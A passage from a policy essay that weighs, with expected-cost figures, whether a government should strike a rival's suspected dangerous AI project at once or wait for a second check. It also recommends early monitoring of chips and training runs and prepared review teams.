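| Attack at once | 0.73C |
| Wait for the second check, with no chance that the project finishes first | 0.31C |
| Wait, with a 50% chance that a real project finishes first | 1.51C |
| Interrupt the project during the check, at a cost of 0.1C if it is harmless | 0.38C |

Waiting is better than attacking at once if a real project has less than about an 18% chance of finishing first. Above that, the objection is correct on these numbers, unless the government can safely interrupt the project while it checks. The interruption has to reliably keep the project paused, and nobody has shown that sabotage can do this.

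A large enough L makes a second check pointless even when there is plenty of time for one. If L is a hundred times C, the threshold for attacking is 1%. A second check that found nothing would lower the probability only from 27% to about 4%, so the government would attack anyway. People who set L that high may therefore reject a delay for reasons that have little to do with speed. A high enough C would make the check useful again.

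Fast progress also pushes states to act on early, ambiguous signs. That is a reason to start monitoring chips and large training runs long before the dangerous stage, as MIRI recommends, so that reviewers have more time and better records.

Governments could shorten the delay by preparing in advance. A review team could be on call with access to the original data and a deadline of, say, 48 hours, and diplomats could have a list of questions ready for the rival. The reviewers should check the estimate of the time remaining as carefully as the evidence about the project. Both involve forecasting, and an official who already wants to attack has a reason to understate the time remaining.
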